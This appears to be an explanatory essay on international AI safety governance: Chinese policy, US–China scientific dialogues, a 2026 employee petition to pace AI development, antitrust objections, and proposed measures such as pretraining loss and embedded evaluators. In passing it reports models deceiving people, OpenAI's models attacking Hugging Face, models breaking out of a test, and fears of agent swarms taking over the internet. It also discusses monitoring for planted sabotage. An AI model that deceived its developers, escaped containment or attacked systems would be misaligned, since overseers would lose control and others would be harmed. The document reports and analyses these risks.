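Chinese officials have discussed the risk of losing control of AI for several years. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, mentions that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A second version followed a year later. Both versions guide standards and companies, but they are not laws and do not require anyone to pause development.

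In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

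The essay gives Chinese researchers political cover to discuss extreme risks, and makes it harder for American companies to argue that China does not take such risks seriously. Its practical importance is less certain, because an essay in Qiushi can prepare the way for policy but cannot impose a duty on Alibaba or DeepSeek. China published the draft export controls only weeks earlier, so its leaders seem to regard AI as both a danger and a national asset. The American government takes a similar approach, testing models for weapons risks while promising to win the AI race.

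### Whether scientists can keep a common view

Since October 2023, Western and Chinese scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to try to agree on the dangers of AI. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University from China. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or deceiving its developers.

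In September 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to fund research on checking one another's safety claims. At the Dialogues' July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, participants called for developers to show that systems are safe before deploying them, citing new evidence that some models deceive people.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more technical. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore that April, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment.

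They also looked for research that rivals could share without helping each other get ahead. Competing aircraft makers share some safety information because a crash harms confidence in flying generally. Similarly, two AI developers could work together on methods for confirming that a model stays within an agreed limit. The international mechanism that AI company employees called for in July 2026 would also require such methods.

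These statements show that prominent scientists can describe the risks in similar terms despite political rivalry. They are weaker evidence about researchers in general, because the people who accept invitations to such meetings probably already worry about the risks. The Shanghai dialogue and the Singapore meeting also came before the travel controls of 2026, so they cannot show whether such agreement will continue under those controls.

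There is some reason for optimism, because scientists can maintain a common view through papers, open models and video calls, and the draft export rules do not restrict published work. Most of the Chinese participants in the dialogues come from universities and state-backed laboratories, while the reported travel limits mainly affect private companies. Yao can probably discuss red lines with Bengio without revealing how any company trains its models.

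But the researchers who train those models know things that the professors don't, such as which tests a company skipped and whether a model's written reasoning became less reliable during training. If these researchers cannot travel or speak freely, the two countries may continue to agree on the danger while knowing less about whether each other's companies are addressing it. American secrecy has the same effect, so lifting China's travel limits would solve only part of the problem.

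Politics can disrupt the dialogues too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence worked with the organisers of the March 2024 meeting and helped scientists there agree on red lines. A year later the US government put the academy on a trade blacklist that restricts its access to American technology, saying it was helping China's military. The academy objected. Whether or not the accusation is true, an American company's lawyers now have a good reason to discourage joint projects with the academy.

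### From statements to action

The clearest action related to the dialogues came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped convene the 2025 meeting. That July, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk-management framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against these lines and reported that none had crossed a red line, although several had reached a yellow one. The shared terminology suggests that the scientists' discussions had some influence on the framework, but the laboratory was already working on safety and might have written a similar one anyway.

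No published evidence shows that the scientists' red lines led companies to make safety commitments. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set that December, but governments and an industry association organised these commitments. The Singapore Consensus gave funders a list of research worth supporting. Britain's Alignment Project funds some of the same kinds of work, but the institute behind it had been planning alignment research before the Singapore meeting.

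No government has turned the dialogues' red lines into a binding international agreement. The closest the American and Chinese leaders have come is a narrower agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This did not require either country to give up any AI research, and the joint announcement provided no way to check compliance.

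American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but issued no joint statement. China Money Network reports that after Xi's 2026 visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to resume discussions on AI. If those discussions concentrate on the risks that scientists in both countries have already described, officials can build on that work. They will still have to decide what inspectors may see and whether Chinese engineers may travel to explain it to them.

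## The 2026 employee statement on pacing AI development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to prepare a way of slowing AI development in case the world needs one. They warn in their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that companies may be close to automating AI research. Models would then do most of the design and training of their successors, and could build each new generation faster than people can understand it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

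The signatories made one request, that the government support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. For example, a technical tool might measure how much of a company's research is done by AI, and a governance tool might be a body with the authority to set a limit.

The signatories wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying of the many signatories he had spoken to, "They don't want a pause."

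The signatories say they turned to a government because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. This is the prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* points out.

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, had gone much further, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. But its best-known supporters were mostly outside the leading companies, and those companies did not pause.

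### Who signed

The programmer akrolsmir saved the list of names on launch day in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). That evening, Andrew Trask estimated what share of each workforce had signed. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Names at launch | Share of all names | Estimated share of workforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
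| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The exact percentages in the last column are unreliable. Trask took each company's workforce size from LinkedIn, where people may leave an old job on their profile or never list the new one. He counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which double-counts anyone who wrote "Google DeepMind, Google". His figure of about 10,000 for Google's workforce seems to cover mainly DeepMind, but the signatories include people from Google Cloud. Anthropic's lead is probably too large for these errors to explain.

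The signatories also included a recruiter and several salespeople, alongside people who train frontier models, so the figures aren't percentages of researchers. The senior signatories matter more for coordination because they can change what a company does. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines. By 4 August the total had passed 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a press release in which Congressman Josh Gottheimer called for mandatory rules.

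At launch, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, withheld their names. About half of the first signatories of the spring's solidarity letter on military use had done the same. Signing openly was presumably safer this time because Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the statement.

Four American companies supplied 98 per cent of the names. At least 11 of the other 18 came from Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and two smaller companies, so Chinese companies and Elon Musk's xAI can have contributed at most seven between them. Mowshowitz calls xAI the one conspicuous absence. Universities, defence bodies and government institutes are missing because the statement was for employees of frontier companies. It therefore does not show what researchers in those institutions think, although any international slowdown would need some of them to design, check or obey it.

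### How rivals came to sign the same text

On 4 June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The employee statement came out a week later.

It is unclear who first proposed or drafted the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so it was not purely a protest by staff. Companies can use a petition from their own staff to ask for something that would look self-serving if executives asked alone. They can also soften the request, and OpenAI was careful in its endorsement to place any slowdown "at some point in the future".

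Meta's leaders were less united. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Several prominent signatories, including Jan Leike and John Schulman, had worked for one another's companies. Schulman and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had both backed the 2025 paper on readable reasoning. Three other signatories, Jacob Coxon, Josh Engels and Jasmine Wang, left their companies later in 2026.

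Such connections would have made it easier to pass a draft between rivals and to trust that it wasn't a trick, but this is only a guess. A frightening incident and the support of two large employers might have produced much the same list of signatories without any old friendships. Comparing the job histories of signatories with those of colleagues who did not sign would help distinguish between these explanations.

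### What common knowledge can do

Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before July, an OpenAI researcher may have suspected that people at Google were worried, without knowing whether those people suspected the same of OpenAI. A public list of names removes that doubt because researchers at both companies can see it.

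How much this helps depends on the payoffs. In the two-company game, a company's trust in its rival mattered only when cutting corners carried a penalty, so without one a list of signatures could make no difference. With the example's penalty of 1.5, a list that raised a company's estimate of the chance that its rival would take care from 40 to 60 per cent would change its best choice.

The statement therefore largely met one requirement of coordination, which is that all sides share a view of the risk and know that they share it. It did not show the companies what their rivals were doing, give them a way to check, or penalise any company that stopped cooperating.

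The signatories agreed that the option to pace AI development should exist, but they could easily disagree about when to use it. In comments that some of them added, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown would put AI into a few hands.

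### The main objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement was too weak. He welcomed its sentence about progress outrunning human control, but called "that outcome is not guaranteed" a feeble way to describe experts' disagreement over whether AI has a 2–20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. He wrote that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed like that about it. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either the models that had recently broken out of a test or future machines that replace humanity, and that ordinary security measures would be useless against those machines.

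Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was deliberate and right, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. The comments support him, since Hadfield and Sawyer would probably not have signed Soares's version. But the ambiguity will cause problems later, because someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent will want to slow down at a very different time from someone who puts it at 90 per cent, and the signatories have not settled that disagreement.

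Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the signatories of bad faith: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to the engineers, who can only resign, but Amodei and a few others do have the power to stop. They answer that a company that stops alone gives up its lead without making the world safer. That may be true of stopping, but it is a less convincing reason to wait for the US government before doing anything, and within two months Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

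Other critics suspected that slowing development would protect established companies from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. A leading company may well benefit if every company keeps its present position.

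The list of signatories does not establish whether the statement was an attempt to limit competition. Nearly half came from Anthropic, which could reflect a leading company protecting its position or one that attracts people worried about AI. Schulman's signature is harder to explain as self-interest, because his company, Thinking Machines, is a start-up that barriers to competition might shut out. The effect on competition would depend largely on how the rules were designed. A limit on only the most capable models would mainly affect the leaders, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would hurt small companies most.

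China is the hardest problem. The Next Web quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who saw no reason for Chinese developers to hold back because American ones did. The signatories had asked for an international effort for this reason, but they could not commit any government to it, including their own. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, argued that America and China would be enough to begin with. Some of the experts Nolan describes would model a deal on nuclear arms control, with inspections and limits on both sides. After Xi's visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each country warn the other about an escaped model, but it doesn't limit how quickly either builds new models.

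### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Even if American companies agreed on a slowdown, the courts might forbid it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, partly because the society justified the ban by arguing that competition itself would endanger the public.

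The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over an AI slowdown, filed on 18 September, cite the employees' July statement as evidence. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for chatbot subscriptions and argue that slower progress makes these worth less. They trace the start of the alleged coordination to the July statement, but date most of it to 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him.

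The statement alone is probably a weak basis for a legal claim, because American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act. The September exchange looks riskier because executives were discussing what their own companies should do. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself, but solving the race problem seems to require an agreement.

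AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether companies need an exemption or whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel.

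The answer may depend on the kind of cooperation. Companies can share a way to detect a dangerous model and still compete, but a promise to delay the next model for six months would restrict competition and affect consumers whatever the motive. If Congress set the same limit for every developer, companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private bargain, and a broad exemption would be unnecessary. Amodei asked for less, writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between companies "or at least" enabled them.

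### From an option to a plan

Less than seven weeks after the employees asked for the means to slow down, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to use them. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling AI agents. By September 2026 he thought AI was speeding up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

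By "pacing", Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training continues. His plan has three parts:

- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff, lasting access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
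- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed only to that part. The other two parts need the cooperation that the July signatories had found missing.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among the signatories. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to test whether they work, and a board committee at each company to study the auditors' reports.

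The accord reached further than the employees had, because it brought in Musk's xAI and the chief executive who had complained about doom, but it was weaker in most other respects. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. The text states that it may "make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor could rate a company's controls excellent even if the company was developing AI as fast as it could.

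*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier more generally. Unlike the accord, a law could punish a company that broke the rules. Amodei still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

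Amodei also describes an informal penalty that depends on researchers having several possible employers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is a chief executive describing his own company's good influence, and he names no examples here. Dispersal could plausibly reward care in this way, but only for practices that applicants can see, which would exclude a company's private decision to train its next model a little faster.

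### Measuring a slowdown

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and said that embedded evaluators would monitor them.

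OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested another measure in November. His measure, pretraining loss, shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, or token, before any later training. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that really comes next, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = *e*^loss

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. As a hypothetical example, companies could agree not to train a model with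 a perplexity below 3 until monitors could catch 99 per cent of planted sabotage.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve, information that companies rarely disclose, and welcomed work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so a company could stop at the limit and still make its model more capable.

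The companies would also need to test on the same text. A company is unlikely to give private text to a rival, and public text would soon end up in training data. An independent evaluator could keep the text secret and run the test for all the companies.

Computing power looks easier to measure, but a limit on it would not account for better training methods, which let a company build a stronger model with the same computers. Researchers who change employers can take these methods with them.

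Checking is also difficult, as METR found when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states its main conclusions about risk freely but reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate concern, and it will arise in any serious inspection, because details that show how quickly a company is advancing may also show its rivals how to catch up. Much of the removed evidence was also open to several interpretations, so access alone did not give METR a clear answer.

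Rivals would therefore have to trust the evaluator's verdict without seeing the grounds for it. They might accept this if the same evaluator inspected all of them. As in the repeated game, promises are easier to keep when breaches are detected quickly, and an on-site evaluator could notice a forbidden training run months before the model's release. But somebody must then act on the finding, and under the September accord the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board.
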